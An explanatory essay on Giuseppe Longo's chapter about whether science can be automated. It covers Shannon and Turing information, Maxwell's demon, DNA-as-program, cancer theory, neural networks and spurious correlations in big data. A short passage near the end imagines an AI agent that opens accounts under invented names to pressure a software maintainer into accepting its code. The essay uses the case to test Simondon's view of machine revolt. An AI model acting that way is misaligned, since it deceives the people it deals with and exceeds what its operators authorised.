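# Giuseppe Longo's "Information at the Threshold of Interpretation" and automated science

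## The chapter and the dispute over automated science

Automated science is research in which machines carry out steps such as forming hypotheses, running experiments, analysing results or proving theorems. Computers have done parts of this work for decades. Philosophers, physicists and programmers disagree about whether they could do all of it, with no scientist in charge. The mathematician Giuseppe Longo takes up this dispute in *Information at the Threshold of Interpretation* (2019), where he argues that science is a human construction of meaning and that a machine which processes information, however well, is doing something else.

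Longo is a logician and computer scientist at the CNRS, France's national research organisation, and at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris. His early work concerned the mathematics behind programming languages, on which he published *Categories, Types and Structures* with Andrea Asperti in 1991. He later turned to the theory of biology, and he also has an affiliation at the medical school of Tufts University in Boston. With Francis Bailly he worked on a mathematical account of how organisms gain complexity, and he joined the cancer researchers Ana Soto and Carlos Sonnenschein in a theory of how cells multiply. He complains that people describe cells, brains and even the universe as computers, but he has spent much of his life on the theory of computation and admires it, and he calls digital machines "fantastic" more than once.

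The chapter appeared in *A Critical Reflection on Automated Science: Will Science Remain Human?* (2020). The editors, Marta Bertolaso and Fabio Sterpetti, took the subtitle's question from a conference in Rome in March 2018. In *Introduction. Human Perspectives on the Quest for Knowledge*, they ask whether machines can replace scientists in crucial parts of their work. They point out that anyone who thinks a machine can make discoveries assumes that ampliative reasoning, whose conclusions go beyond what the premises contain, follows an algorithm. Enthusiasts tend to leave this assumption unstated, and the editors remark that it is not easy to prove.

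Longo's chapter is the fourth of five in the volume's first part, "Can Discovery Be Automated?", and the other four give quite different answers. Paul Humphreys cautiously welcomes automated methods. Sandra Mitchell proposes to treat machine learning as an instrument that extends human thinking much as a telescope extends sight, and she compares it with the nuclear magnetic resonance technology used to work out the structure of proteins. Mieke Boon grants that machine learning is good at classifying and recognising patterns, but denies that it provides the understanding scientists need when, for instance, they look for an analogy that lets them see a problem differently. Sterpetti argues that the hope of automating science depends on a mistaken picture of mathematics as deduction from axioms. In his view, mathematicians advance largely by non-deductive reasoning, which cannot be mechanised.

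### Information without meaning

Longo starts from two mathematical theories of information, which he names after Alan Turing and Claude Shannon. Turing's grew out of a crisis in geometry. In the nineteenth century mathematicians found consistent geometries other than Euclid's, so they could no longer base the certainty of geometry on its match with physical space. David Hilbert proposed to base it on axioms alone, provided that no one could derive a contradiction from them. A proof would then be a chain of signs that anyone could check without knowing what a point or a line is. Hilbert's student Hermann Weyl recalled him insisting that tables, chairs and mugs should do just as well as points, lines and planes. Before logicians in the 1930s could show the limits of this method, they had to define exactly what it means to follow a rule mechanically. Turing's definition, from 1936, was an imaginary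 machine that reads signs and replaces them according to a fixed list of instructions.

A small case shows how little the machine needs. Take a row of 0s and 1s and start at the right-hand end. If the sign is 1, write 0 and move one place to the left; if it is 0, write 1 and stop. The row 1011 turns into 1100. A person who reads the rows as binary numbers sees that eleven has become twelve, so the rule adds one. The machine works without that reading, and the same rule would serve for a row of black and white pebbles. Longo calls this sign pushing: the rewriting or transmitting of signs by fixed rules without reference to what they mean. (Computer scientists usually say "symbol pushing". He avoids the phrase because the Greek root of "symbol" means to bring together, and for him that already implies meaning.)

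Shannon's 1948 theory deals with sending signs from one place to another. The receiver knows which signs might arrive and how probable each one is, and a rare sign is more informative than a common one. A sign with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits. If someone draws a card from a well-shuffled pack of 32, each card has a probability of 1/32, so a message naming the card carries −log₂(1/32) = 5 bits. Five is also the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the card if each answer halves the remaining cards. A message giving only the colour, red or black, carries one bit. Because of the logarithm, the amounts from separate draws add up. If someone puts the card back, reshuffles and draws again, any particular pair of draws has a probability of 1/1,024, and naming both cards carries ten bits. A card's value in the game doesn't affect the amount, so a winning ace and a losing seven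 each carry five bits.

Longo illustrates this with a remark by the biologist André Lwoff, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1965 with François Jacob and Jacques Monod. Lwoff observed in 1969 that a theorem by Einstein and a random assembly of letters contain the same amount of information if they have the same number of letters. This assumes that every letter is equally likely at every place, whatever came before it. Each of 26 letters then carries log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits, and a hundred of them carry 470 bits. But in real English prose, *e* is far more common than *z*, and a *u* after a *q* carries almost no information because the reader expects it. A count that allowed for these patterns would normally give the theorem fewer bits than the random letters. This corrects Lwoff but hardly weakens Longo's use of the remark, since neither count depends on whether the theorem is true or what it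 is about.

None of this is a defect in the two theories. Because Turing and Shannon separated signs from their meaning, and from any particular material, people can send the same message by drum, smoke or electric pulse and process it on any suitable machine. Longo's objection is to a slide from one sense of "information" to another. He speaks of a threshold of interpretation, the line between information as bare signs and information that someone has given a meaning. Interpretation, for him, is a human proposal that gives meaning to signs or phenomena, and he traces the capacity for it back to living bodies and their history. (The computer programs called interpreters, he points out, have nothing to do with it.)

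### The case for automation

Anderson (2008), then editor of the technology magazine *Wired*, made the boldest statement of the opposite view in his essay for the magazine, *The End of Theory*. He claimed that with enough data, correlations make models and causal explanations unnecessary. His first examples came from Google. The company ranked web pages by counting links to them, without an account of why one page was better than another. It translated between languages without knowing them, and given enough text, Anderson wrote, it could turn Klingon into Farsi as easily as French into German. It also matched advertisements to pages without any theory of advertising or of the pages' content.

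Anderson then turned to science, which he called the big target. He wrote that physicists had replaced Newton's models with quantum mechanics, itself presumably a caricature of something more complex, and had since drifted into speculation because the experiments that could refute their theories cost too much. Geneticists had learned that the school account of dominant and recessive genes simplified reality even more than Newton's laws did, and the more they learned, the further they seemed from a complete model. His best example was Craig Venter, who from 2003 sequenced the DNA in samples of seawater and later of air. Venter found thousands of unknown species of bacteria and other organisms, but could say almost nothing about what they looked like or how they lived. For each one, he had only a sequence unlike any other in the database. Anderson thought that Venter had advanced biology more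 than anyone else of his generation by doing this.

The examples in Anderson's essay have some force. Google's translations were useful to people who had no theory of language, and a biologist who waited for a theory of marine ecosystems before sampling the sea would have missed the bacteria. Longo's chapter does not reply to Anderson, but it cites a paper on big data in which Longo and the computer scientist Cristian Calude discuss the claim.

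Anderson used a false quotation as evidence. He claimed that Peter Norvig, then Google's research director, had updated the statistician George Box's maxim that all models are wrong but some are useful to "All models are wrong, and increasingly you can succeed without them." Norvig replied in *All we want are the facts, ma'am*: "That's a silly statement, I didn't say it, and I disagree with it." *Wired*'s fact-checkers had asked him about a similar sentence before publication, and he had told them that he quoted Box's own words. His point had been that if a model is going to be wrong anyway, one might let a computer learn it quickly from data instead of having a person derive it laboriously. Every example in his talk had involved a model. For instance, a spelling corrector trained on data still rests on the assumption that people more often get a word slightly wrong than very wrong. When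 Norvig asked Anderson about the article in person that summer, Anderson said he had been "going for a reaction."

Norvig did think that Anderson had noticed something important. In messy fields, especially those involving human behaviour, there may be no law as short as *F = ma*. The best available theory may be a complex model that a computer has estimated from a large amount of data and that even its discoverer does not fully understand. This claim is more modest than the claim that theory has ended, and harder to dismiss.

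Humphreys, a philosopher at the University of Virginia, had worried about such models for years. He distinguished a hybrid scenario, in which people deal with science that machines carry out at least in part, from an automated scenario, in which, as the Aeon essay *More-than-human science* describes it, computers take over science completely. In the hybrid scenario, someone has to translate what the machine does into terms that scientists can use and criticise. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti 2026) reconstructs why Humphreys expected this translation to fail at times. Scientific instruments had long ago taken over part of the work of the senses. People still build the hardware, software and architecture of deep neural networks, but the details of the internal representations form inside the computer and may capture patterns for which humans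 have no concepts. Humphreys called this representational opacity.

Opacity seems to be a reason both to welcome such methods and to be cautious about them. A method that can represent what no person could is worth having, but it can also go wrong without anyone noticing. Ratti gives the example of a network that sorts medical images into cancer and non-cancer using a non-medical detail that happens to be encoded in the image. Bertolaso and Sterpetti call Humphreys's view moderately optimistic, while Ratti calls it pessimistic, at least about human control, and objects that scientists keep meaningful control over other important components of a machine learning system.

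The recent case for full autonomy starts from the same difficulty. *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion 2026), an essay in *Daedalus*, draws on Mario Krenn's work, in which programs design physics experiments. One design led in 2017 to a new way of entangling photons, or linking their quantum states. Physicists typically need weeks to understand a solution of this kind. More recently, Krenn and two colleagues used AI to design detectors for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that colliding stars send out. They obtained more than a dozen designs that are, in theory, more sensitive than those that hundreds of researchers had developed over decades. They could check the designs by calculation, but after half a year of analysis they still did not understand why the designs worked.

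Krenn and the philosopher Heather Champion want to build understanding into the machines rather than treat it as a luxury. In their ten questions for a future of artificial scientists, they ask what understanding, motivation, curiosity, surprise, interest, creativity and novelty are, and whether anyone can define them without mentioning human beings and in a form that a program can maximise. Their remaining questions concern machines that teach their discoveries to people, the automation of the philosophy of science, and the role left to humans, who on this view would still set the broad directions of research and decide what to fund. They borrow their criterion for understanding from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who hold that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it and can recognise the theory's characteristic consequences without exact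 calculation. The definition does not require a human mind, but "without exact calculation" is an awkward condition to test in a computer.

Surprise is the trait that bears most directly on Longo. Krenn and Champion list several measures of it that programmers already use, including Shannon's, which treats improbable observations as surprising, and Bayesian surprise, which measures how far an observation changes the observer's beliefs. If *p(h)* is the probability of a hypothesis *h* before the observation and *q(h)* its probability afterwards, Bayesian surprise is the sum of *q(h)* log₂[*q(h)*/*p(h)*] over all the hypotheses. An observation that settles an even choice between two hypotheses scores one bit, and one that changes no beliefs scores zero. Lwoff's random letters would still be surprising by Shannon's measure, but they would bring no Bayesian surprise to a reader who expected random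 letters, whereas a theorem might bring a good deal. Bayesian surprise therefore does more than count signs. Krenn and Champion admit that neither formula captures the emotion that scientists feel. Both measures also depend on a list that somebody or something has to come up with in advance, of possible signs for Shannon's measure and of possible hypotheses for Bayesian surprise.

*Automating the Practice of Science*, by Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), takes a position between Longo's and that of the advocates of autonomy. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it in 2025. One co-author is Ross King, whose robot Adam formed hypotheses about yeast genes and ran the experiments to test them. A later robot, Eve, screens compounds that might become drugs, and the A-Lab in Berkeley synthesises inorganic materials. Such automation promises faster discovery and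 results that other laboratories can more easily reproduce. Musslick and colleagues distinguish two sorts of limit on it. Technological limits may recede as machines improve, but limits that come from the goals of science are different, because being able to test ten thousand compounds does not settle which disease most deserves the effort. They suggest that full automation may be neither feasible nor desirable.

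Supporters of automated science disagree among themselves about whether prediction can replace theory. Krenn and Champion imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every experiment in particle physics, and they say that scientists would not be satisfied with it. On this point they side with Longo against Anderson, as does Norvig, who thinks theory has expanded into new forms. Supporters disagree with Longo more sharply over whether a machine can invent ideas and choose its own questions. Krenn and Champion treat this as a research programme, with traits to define and programs to write, but Longo holds that rewriting signs by rules, however fast, is the wrong kind of activity for inventing ideas or choosing questions.

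## Longo's case that meaning comes from living beings

Longo begins with early humans looking at the night sky. The points of light meant nothing until people joined some of them with lines and could show each other a lion or a bison. The figures helped them find their way and recognise the seasons, though he suspects that the shared myth came first. In Longo, Sarti and Zalamea (2025), a dialogue between three mathematicians, he adds the animals painted on the walls of Lascaux and Altamira, some of them as bare outlines. A horse has no line around it, so whoever drew its outline invented a border, which Longo counts as a mathematical act. He thinks people still do science by picking out a piece of the world and giving it contours and a name, and that the world resists some of these attempts more than others.

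### The amoeba and the embryo

Longo traces this ability back to movement. A chemical or a knock that reaches a moving amoeba either helps or hinders what it is already doing. In his sense, the event means something to the amoeba, long before there are brains or words. He cites a 2008 experiment in which Tetsu Saigusa and colleagues exposed slime moulds to cold, dry air at regular intervals. The moulds slowed down each time, and slowed down again when the next exposure was due but did not come.

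He argues that machines cannot have meaning of this kind because people assemble them from separate parts. A child grows from a fertilised egg rather than being put together from limbs and organs. The egg divides, and its descendant cells become nerve, muscle or skin while the embryo remains a single living thing that responds as a whole. A machine cannot respond as a whole until someone has assembled it.

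This is a weak argument as it stands. Suppose chemists assembled an amoeba molecule by molecule, and it then crawled, fed and divided like any other. Longo would have to either deny that a knock meant anything to it or accept that assembly is no obstacle to meaning. Neural networks are also a problem for his argument. Engineers assemble the chips, but they start the network with random connections and adjust them all together during training. Units with different jobs emerge, which looks more like differentiation than like gluing on a nose.

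An amoeba, unlike a network, has a stake in the outcome because it must keep rebuilding itself and dies if it doesn't feed. Longo also mentions this self-maintenance, which would support his argument better than embryology does. Even then, he would only have shown where meaning began on Earth. He concedes that several "critical transitions" separate the amoeba from human knowledge, and he doesn't explain why a machine could not join the process at a later one.

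### Maxwell's demon

Longo accepts work on either side of the threshold of interpretation, but he objects when authors move from bare signs to meaning without noticing. His first example of this comes from physics.

In 1867 James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being, now called Maxwell's demon, at a door between two chambers of gas. It lets fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other, so one chamber warms up and the other cools down without anyone doing any work. That would lower the entropy of the gas (roughly, its disorder), but under the second law of thermodynamics the entropy of an isolated system doesn't fall. The physicist Léon Brillouin replied in 1956 that the demon has to detect the molecules first, which takes energy and produces at least as much entropy as the sorting removes.

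Longo admires this, because physicists had treated measurement in classical physics as if it took no energy. But he thinks the vocabulary did harm. Brillouin wrote of a demon that turns information into negative entropy, and others concluded that information must be everywhere, since entropy is. Yet Brillouin pointed out that an automatic gadget could replace the demon, and a gadget needs energy but no knowledge. Brillouin also wanted to remove the human element from information, but his account of measurement depended on a person who chooses what to measure and builds the instrument.

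Shannon's average information per sign, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, has the same form as the entropy of a physical system, −*k* Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* runs over the probabilities of the system's microscopic states and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. They are still different quantities, because a number of bits has no physical dimension, while entropy is energy divided by temperature. Longo compares this with Schrödinger's equation for a quantum particle, which has the same form as the equation for the spread of heat apart from its coefficients, one of them imaginary, even though a quantum state is not a kind of heat.

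Physicists can still convert one into the other. A bit corresponds to *k* ln 2, or 9.57 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per kelvin. Rolf Landauer of IBM argued in 1961 that anyone who erases a bit must pass at least this much entropy to the surroundings, which at 300 kelvin (about room temperature) means 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. In 2012 a group including Eric Lutz and Sergio Ciliberto, whose work Longo praises, erased a bit stored in the position of a microscopic bead in a laser trap. The heat released approached Landauer's limit as they slowed the erasure.

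Longo goes too far when he calls *k* ln 2 the least entropy that any irreversible process produces. If a single gas molecule confined to half of a box spreads into the whole box, entropy rises by *k* ln 2. If it spreads into a space only 1 per cent larger, entropy rises by *k* ln 1.01, about a seventieth as much, and that process is also irreversible. Landauer's limit applies to erasing a bit and sets the minimum entropy that the surroundings gain. Resetting a random bit lowers the memory's own entropy by *k* ln 2, so in the ideal case total entropy doesn't rise.

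Brillouin's argument also needs correcting. Landauer's colleague Charles Bennett showed in 1982 that a demon could in principle measure molecules without dissipating energy, and would have to dissipate it only when clearing its memory for the next round. Longo therefore cannot use Brillouin to prove that every measurement is irreversible. The link between bits and entropy is also closer than the one between quantum waves and heat, because a stored bit is a physical system to which both formulas apply. Longo's main point still holds, however, because erasing a random bit takes the same minimum energy whatever the bit stood for.

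### DNA as a program

Longo thinks the same confusion in biology has led to deaths. Jacob, who had worked out with Monod how bacteria switch genes on and off, wrote in 1970 that the idea of a genetic program likened the genetic material of an egg to a computer's magnetic tape. In 1992 Walter Gilbert, a leader of the Human Genome Project, looked forward to holding up a compact disc and saying, "Here is a human being, this is me."

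Longo asks where the cell keeps its operating system and its compiler, the program that translates other programs into machine instructions. The biologist Antoine Danchin took such questions seriously and described bacteria as computers that make computers. Longo rejects the comparison because software can move from one material to another. In an interview with Paolo Bartolini, he recalls that students in Manchester marked Turing's centenary in 2012 by building a working Turing machine out of Lego. He will accept that molecular biologists have found the cell's software when they can move its program into DNA made of Lego and get a working cell. For now, he sees DNA as a particular molecule that the cell uses according to circumstances. Its twists and tensions in three dimensions affect which genes are active.

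The best reply comes from a 2010 experiment in Venter's laboratory. His team chemically made a bacterial genome from a sequence stored in a computer file and put it into a cell of a related species. The cell's descendants took on the characteristics of the species in the file. Much of what matters about DNA can therefore be stored on a computer as letters alone. But the team needed a living cell to receive the DNA, and nobody has made a living cell from a file alone.

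The metaphor also shaped what biologists looked for. In *The Biological Consequences of the Computational World* (2017), Longo quotes Monod's view that a code works only if molecules fit each other exactly, as in the Boolean algebra of computers. On that assumption, chance is only noise. Yet in 2002 Michael Elowitz and colleagues gave genetically identical bacteria two genes for fluorescent proteins of different colours, under identical controls, and the cells still differed in colour. Longo argues that the belief in exact fit made biologists slow to study pollutants that bind only weakly to hormone receptors but can still disturb them.

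Longo's main example is cancer. Most cancer biologists hold that a tumour starts when a cell acquires mutations that make it multiply out of control. Soto and Sonnenschein assume instead that every cell multiplies and moves unless something restrains it, and that healthy tissue does so. In their theory, carcinogens disturb the tissue, and mutations follow in cells that are stressed or less constrained. Longo points out that benign conditions can carry supposed cancer-driving mutations, and that small groups of tumour cells can behave normally after researchers move them into healthy tissue. He quotes Robert Weinberg, a pioneer of cancer genetics, as writing in 2014 that most carcinogens do not cause mutations. Longo argues that because researchers expected to find the fault in the genetic program, they pursued genetic cures and neglected environmental causes, and therefore prevention.

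Longo is unfair to at least one of his targets, Francis Crick. Crick's "central dogma" of 1958 held that once information has passed into protein it cannot get out again, and by information he meant the order of the units in a molecule. His claim was not about how an embryo develops. Longo describes a stronger dogma, in which DNA holds everything needed to make proteins "and, thus, for ontogenesis", the growth of the whole organism. Some biologists, including Gilbert, did talk that way, but the stronger dogma doesn't follow from Crick's.

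The therapies are harder for him to explain away. Imatinib, which American regulators approved in 2001, blocks the protein made by the fused gene behind chronic myeloid leukaemia. It turned a disease that usually killed within years into one that most patients live with. Tobacco smoke and ultraviolet light, two of the most familiar carcinogens, do damage DNA. In melanoma, a mutation in a gene called BRAF is common, but most ordinary moles carry it too and very few of them turn into cancer, so the mutation alone is not enough to cause the disease. Drugs that block the mutant protein still shrink many of the melanomas that have the mutation, although a single such drug often stops working within a year. These results are hard to explain if mutations are only a consequence of disturbed tissue, or if genes alone cause cancer.

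### Brains and neural networks

For decades AI researchers treated intelligence, too, as a matter of rules for handling signs. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote in 1976 that a "physical symbol system" had the necessary and sufficient means for intelligent action. Longo welcomes deep learning as a break from this approach. A deep network consists of many layers of simple units, and training gradually changes the strength of the connections between them. After training on thousands or millions of pictures of an object, the network picks out features that stay the same when the object turns or the light changes, without anyone having written them down as rules.

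He denies that such a network is a model of the brain. In Longo (2019), *Des hommes et des machines*, a talk at the Collège de France, he distinguishes models from imitations. A model is meant to capture the causes of something, as in Turing's 1952 account of how chemicals that react and diffuse could form patterns in an embryo. An imitation only has to pass for the real thing, as in Turing's 1950 conversation game. Longo thinks neural networks began as models and became imitations as engineers improved them. The same network design can learn to recognise faces or voices, whereas the parts of the brain that handle sight and hearing have very different structures. The brain is also never idle. A person shut up in darkness and silence goes mad, he writes, because the neurons stay active without the body's contact with the world to regulate them.

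Longo's most interesting argument is that hunger, fear or affection determines what an animal remembers and what it forgets. A child learning to catch a ball has to remember its path and ignore its colour. An eagle can spot a mouse behind a bush 200 metres away and ignore a photograph of one a metre away. Longo finds nothing like such feelings in the mathematics of a network, which discards details only because they don't help it match its examples. He blames this lack for some absurd mistakes, such as when a network classified meaningless black and yellow stripes as a school bus.

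These examples date from before 2019, and later systems recognise images far better. The mistakes were never good evidence, even at the time. A character in the dialogue *On logic and generative AI* (2024) remarks that people, too, are easily tricked into irrational behaviour, and imagines extraterrestrials who study the wet chemistry of our nervous system and wonder whether we really understand anything. Longo finds no meaning in a network's equations, but he would find none in a list of the ions crossing a cell membrane either.

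### Machines that act

The networks in the chapter take an input and return an output. Today's AI agents, by contrast, run a program, read the error message and try something else, and can keep this up for a day's worth of skilled work. King's robot Adam used the results of its yeast experiments to choose which hypotheses to test next. Much like the amoeba, these systems act, and something outside them helps or hinders what they are doing.

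Longo could reply that nothing is at stake for agents and robots. Adam doesn't go hungry when a hypothesis fails, and its designers chose its goal. Functionalists, who define a mental state by its causes and effects, would ask what hunger does apart from directing attention, memory and action. If that is all it does, a silicon machine could have a state with the same function. Longo answers that life cannot be separated from its material, from "this skin, smell, cells' membranes". Experiments with agents or robots are unlikely to settle that disagreement, but these systems have refuted the easier argument that machines merely wait for input.

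Longo holds the same position on language models. In a review on *Qeios*, he called a ChatGPT text about purpose in nature an excellent summary and congratulated the system's inventors, but found no new remark in it. *La créativité du vivant face à l'émergence des corrélations* (2025) gives his reasons. A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words. If it always chose the most likely next word, the same question would always get the same answer, so developers make it choose at random among the likelier ones. Longo thinks they did this to create an illusion of creativity. The output can be new and unpredictable, as the shape of a hurricane is. People may find meaning in it as they find an elephant in a cloud, though the sentences behind the output came from humans who meant something. He contrasts this with a jazz singer who tries a new variation on a standard and risks failing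 in front of an audience.

Longo's account describes current models less well than it describes models trained only to predict text. He describes a search through existing sentences, but a trained model computes probabilities for sentences that nobody has written. Developers also train models further on whether their code runs or their answers are correct, which can move them away from the average opinion he expects them to repeat. He is wrong that they cannot produce proofs by contradiction, since current models routinely write them. His argument about the singer's risk is better, because a model has no reputation or livelihood to lose, but it concerns what creating is like for the singer more than how good the song is.

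Other scientists have reached similar conclusions from biology. In *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (2012), Longo, Montévil and Kauffman argued that nobody can derive evolution from laws as physicists derive an orbit, because nobody can list in advance the niches that organisms will create for each other. Kauffman often illustrates this with a screwdriver, whose possible uses nobody can fully list. In 2022 he, Andrea Roli and Johannes Jaeger applied the idea to AI, arguing that an algorithm cannot find truly new uses for things as an organism does, because it works within possibilities its programmers defined. Programmers do define the actions open to an agent, such as typing commands, but so many sequences of commands are possible that this determines little about what the agent will do. Agents regularly reach a goal in ways that surprise the people who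 set it.

### Government by numbers

Longo ends the chapter with politics. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, hoped that feedback could steer a society smoothly towards its goals, as a thermostat holds a temperature. Longo asks what happens to people who disagree about the goals. He argues that economists leave citizens nothing to debate when they present a policy as the mathematical optimum, and he sees the same problem in financial programs that process market data without regard to what the figures represent. Courts are also starting to use automated tools, although judges have to interpret the law in the light of its history. In *Sui limiti del calcolabile*, Longo and Piazza add that computation makes results look objective even though they depend on what people chose to measure.

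This part of the argument doesn't depend on the amoeba, because a functionalist can also agree that somebody picked the quantity a program maximises and should have to answer for it. Longo is less convincing when he gives finance a key role in spreading the language of information to everything else, since Jacob and Monod were writing about genetic programs in the early 1960s, well before computers dominated the markets. He is harsher still in his reading of the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross. He takes their sentence "what cannot be computed cannot be thought" as a ban on thinking anything that Google or Apple cannot compute, but offers no evidence that they meant it that way.

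The chapter ends by quoting the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who wrote that a machine can go wrong and behave like a mad creature but cannot revolt, because revolt means a profound change in the goals that guide one's conduct. In his Collège de France talk, Longo applies this to research. He says scientific work is always a small revolt, because a new idea starts when somebody disagrees and changes the direction of the inquiry.

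An AI agent that misbehaves might look like a counterexample. Suppose a company gives an agent the goal of getting some code accepted into a public software project. The project's maintainer rejects the code, and the agent opens accounts under several invented names to press for its acceptance. Nobody at the company asked for this or would have approved it.

Simondon accepted that machines can go wrong but denied that they can rebel. The agent is still working towards the goal the company gave it, so this isn't revolt in his sense. It doesn't look like a breakdown either, since inventing several people to wear down a maintainer takes some skill. Simondon left out the machine that works well towards its assigned goal but uses means nobody wanted. Such a machine can do serious harm without changing its goal.

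## Can prediction from data replace theory?

People can give a machine the goal of forecasting without specifying what the numbers stand for. If Anderson was right that correlations are enough, machines could do much of science this way. Calude and Longo reply in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (2016) that he was mathematically wrong. Their main argument is that any large enough collection of data contains regularities simply because it is large.

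### Patterns that have to appear

The string 01100110 has 0s in places 1, 4, 5 and 8 and 1s in places 2, 3, 6 and 7, so no three equal digits are evenly spaced. Adding a 0 at the end puts 0s in places 1, 5 and 9, and adding a 1 puts 1s in places 3, 6 and 9. Six of the 256 binary strings of length eight have no such triple, but all 512 strings of length nine have one. Bartel van der Waerden proved in 1927 that, however many different digits are used, every sufficiently long string contains any chosen number of equal digits evenly spaced. If the digits recorded whether marriages and drownings rose together each month, someone could mistake the pattern for a law.

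Frank Ramsey's theorem, from 1930, does the same for relations. At any party of six, there are three guests who all know each other or three who are all strangers. Any one guest either knows at least three of the other five or is a stranger to at least three. If she knows three, then either two of them know each other and form a trio of acquaintances with her, or all three are strangers to one another. If three are strangers to her, the same argument works with acquaintances and strangers swapped. Ramsey showed that for any group size and any fixed number of labels, a big enough collection contains a group of that size whose pairs all have the same label, however the pairs are labelled. The theorem also covers labels on triples and larger sets. Calude and Longo treat the shared label as a correlation.

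Calude and Longo call a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database. They count a string as random if it has no description shorter than itself, unlike a million 0s in a row, which have a very short description. There are 2ⁿ binary strings of length *n*, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ descriptions with fewer than *n* − 10 digits. Fewer than one string in 1,024 therefore has a description more than ten digits shorter than itself, so most long strings are random or very nearly random. The theorems of van der Waerden and Ramsey show that even these strings contain regularities, which are spurious by definition. Calude and Longo conclude that most correlations in very large databases are spurious.

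In a footnote to his chapter, Longo gets one step of this wrong. He writes that van der Waerden's theorem makes all sufficiently long strings compressible, which contradicts the earlier paper. A guaranteed pattern does not necessarily make a string compressible, because the description has to say where the pattern is. In a string of nine binary digits, there are 16 ways to choose three equally spaced places. Identifying the right one takes four binary digits and specifying the repeated digit takes a fifth, so the description uses five digits to replace three.

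The theorems are correct, but they have little bearing on the databases that scientists use. Elwyn Berlekamp showed in 1968 that a string needs more than 10³² digits, far more than the world's computers can store, before it must contain 102 equal digits at equal distances. Paul Erdős showed in 1947 that a party needs more than 2⁵⁰ guests, about a million billion, to guarantee a group of 100 who are all acquaintances or all strangers. The patterns that a database of realistic size must contain are small, and few people would base a law on them.

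A program that searches enough possibilities will still find coincidences that no theorem guarantees. Suppose it compares 20 coin tosses with a million other random series of 20 tosses. On average, about one series will match perfectly, but that series will probably match only about ten of the next 20 tosses. People who build predictive models therefore test them on data the program hasn't seen, which removes most of these coincidences.

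In their count, Calude and Longo also treat all strings as equally likely. They calculate that a random string of 2,048 binary digits has less than one chance in 10⁸² of shrinking by 13.6 per cent, which they give as the average reduction from good compression software. But the software achieves that reduction on files that people keep, so such files are evidently not typical of all possible strings. The proportion of random strings therefore doesn't show how many correlations in real data are accidents.

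Part of the warning still holds, because the more correlations a program tries, the more it will find by chance. Testing a correlation on new data helps only if nobody used those data to choose it and the world hasn't changed in the meantime. A correlation that passes the test may still mislead anyone who acts on it. Calude and Longo mention a 1992 survey of 56,000 students in which those who drank more had lower grades. A university could use this correlation to predict who will fail, whatever its cause. To find out whether grades would rise if students drank less, the university would need an experiment or a causal account.

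Calude and Longo think that mining large databases can enrich the scientific method but cannot replace it, which is close to Norvig's view. They point out that some astronomers could reliably predict solar eclipses by about 1200, and that Chinese doctors in the tenth century noticed that a mild case of smallpox could protect people from a severe one. Newton's laws and the discovery of microbes came much later.

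### Waiting for the past to return

Their other argument doesn't depend on random data. Henri Poincaré proved that many systems governed by fixed laws almost always return close to an earlier state eventually, so a similar past case could help predict the future. But Mark Kac showed in 1947 that the average wait for a return is one divided by the probability of the state, so less probable states take longer to recur on average.

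Calude and Longo illustrate this with two urns, one holding 100 numbered balls and the other empty. Every second, someone draws a number from 1 to 100 at random and moves the ball with that number to the other urn. In the long run, each ball is equally likely to be in either urn, so the probability that all 100 are in the first urn is 1/2¹⁰⁰. On average, it takes about 2¹⁰⁰ seconds for them all to return there, roughly three trillion times the age of the universe.

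However, nobody has to wait that long to predict what the urns will do. If the first urn holds 80 balls, there is an 80 per cent chance that the next number drawn belongs to one of them and the count falls. With 30 balls, the chance is 30 per cent. A program could learn this rule from a record of the counts and apply it to arrangements of balls that have never occurred. The recurrence argument applies to forecasters who look for a past case that matches the present one, but not to those who learn how one state leads to the next.

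### Understanding and predicting

Longo draws a more useful distinction, between understanding and predicting. Physicists understand the motion of dice and rivers very well, but can predict little about where a particular die or river will end up. They explain these motions by general principles, such as the conservation of energy, and know that a falling stone will never "go wrong", even when they can't say where it will land. Darwin's theory of evolution also explains a great deal but predicts little. Astronomers, however, could use the eclipse tables to make predictions without knowing why the tables worked.

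Longo draws a related distinction between equations and programs. An equation for a falling stone describes the fall, which would happen without the equation. A program that shows a stone falling on a screen also prescribes the fall, because it determines exactly which pixels light up and when. No gust of wind affects the fall on the screen unless the programmer has included it. Longo is therefore scathing about Stephen Wolfram's suggestion that we can imagine a universe operating like a Turing machine.

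Longo is right that a stone doesn't fall because something programmed it to. But a simulation of a falling stone prescribes only what the pixels do. It can be wrong about the stone, just as an equation can, and scientists find out by comparing it with real stones. The distinction counts much less against using code to study nature than against the view that nature itself runs on code.

Longo also distinguishes computers from nature on mathematical grounds. A digital computer is a discrete-state machine, which moves by exact steps between separate states, whereas most physical theories describe quantities that vary continuously. Measuring such a quantity gives an interval rather than an exact number, and in some systems differences too small to measure soon become large.

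Repeated doubling shows how this can go wrong. The calculation starts with 0.1 and doubles it at each step, dropping any whole part. Exact arithmetic gives 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and then repeats that cycle forever. A computer using standard double precision follows the cycle closely at first, but it gives 0.5 instead of 0.4 at step 54, then 0 from step 55 on. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, so the computer stores a number that is too large by about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁸. Each step doubles that error and moves the binary digits one place to the left. The stored number has only 55 binary digits after the point, so none remain after step 55.

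Mathematicians reply that, for many chaotic systems, they can prove that some true path with a slightly different start stays close to the computed one. They call this shadowing. In the doubling example, the computed path is exactly right for the number the computer stored. Longo knows this reply but points out that it works in only one direction. There may be a true path near the computed one, but the computer cannot in general follow the true path one asked about. The doubling example supports him, because every number the computer can store in this format eventually goes to 0, whereas almost all real numbers between 0 and 1 never settle. The path that shadows the computed one can therefore be very untypical.

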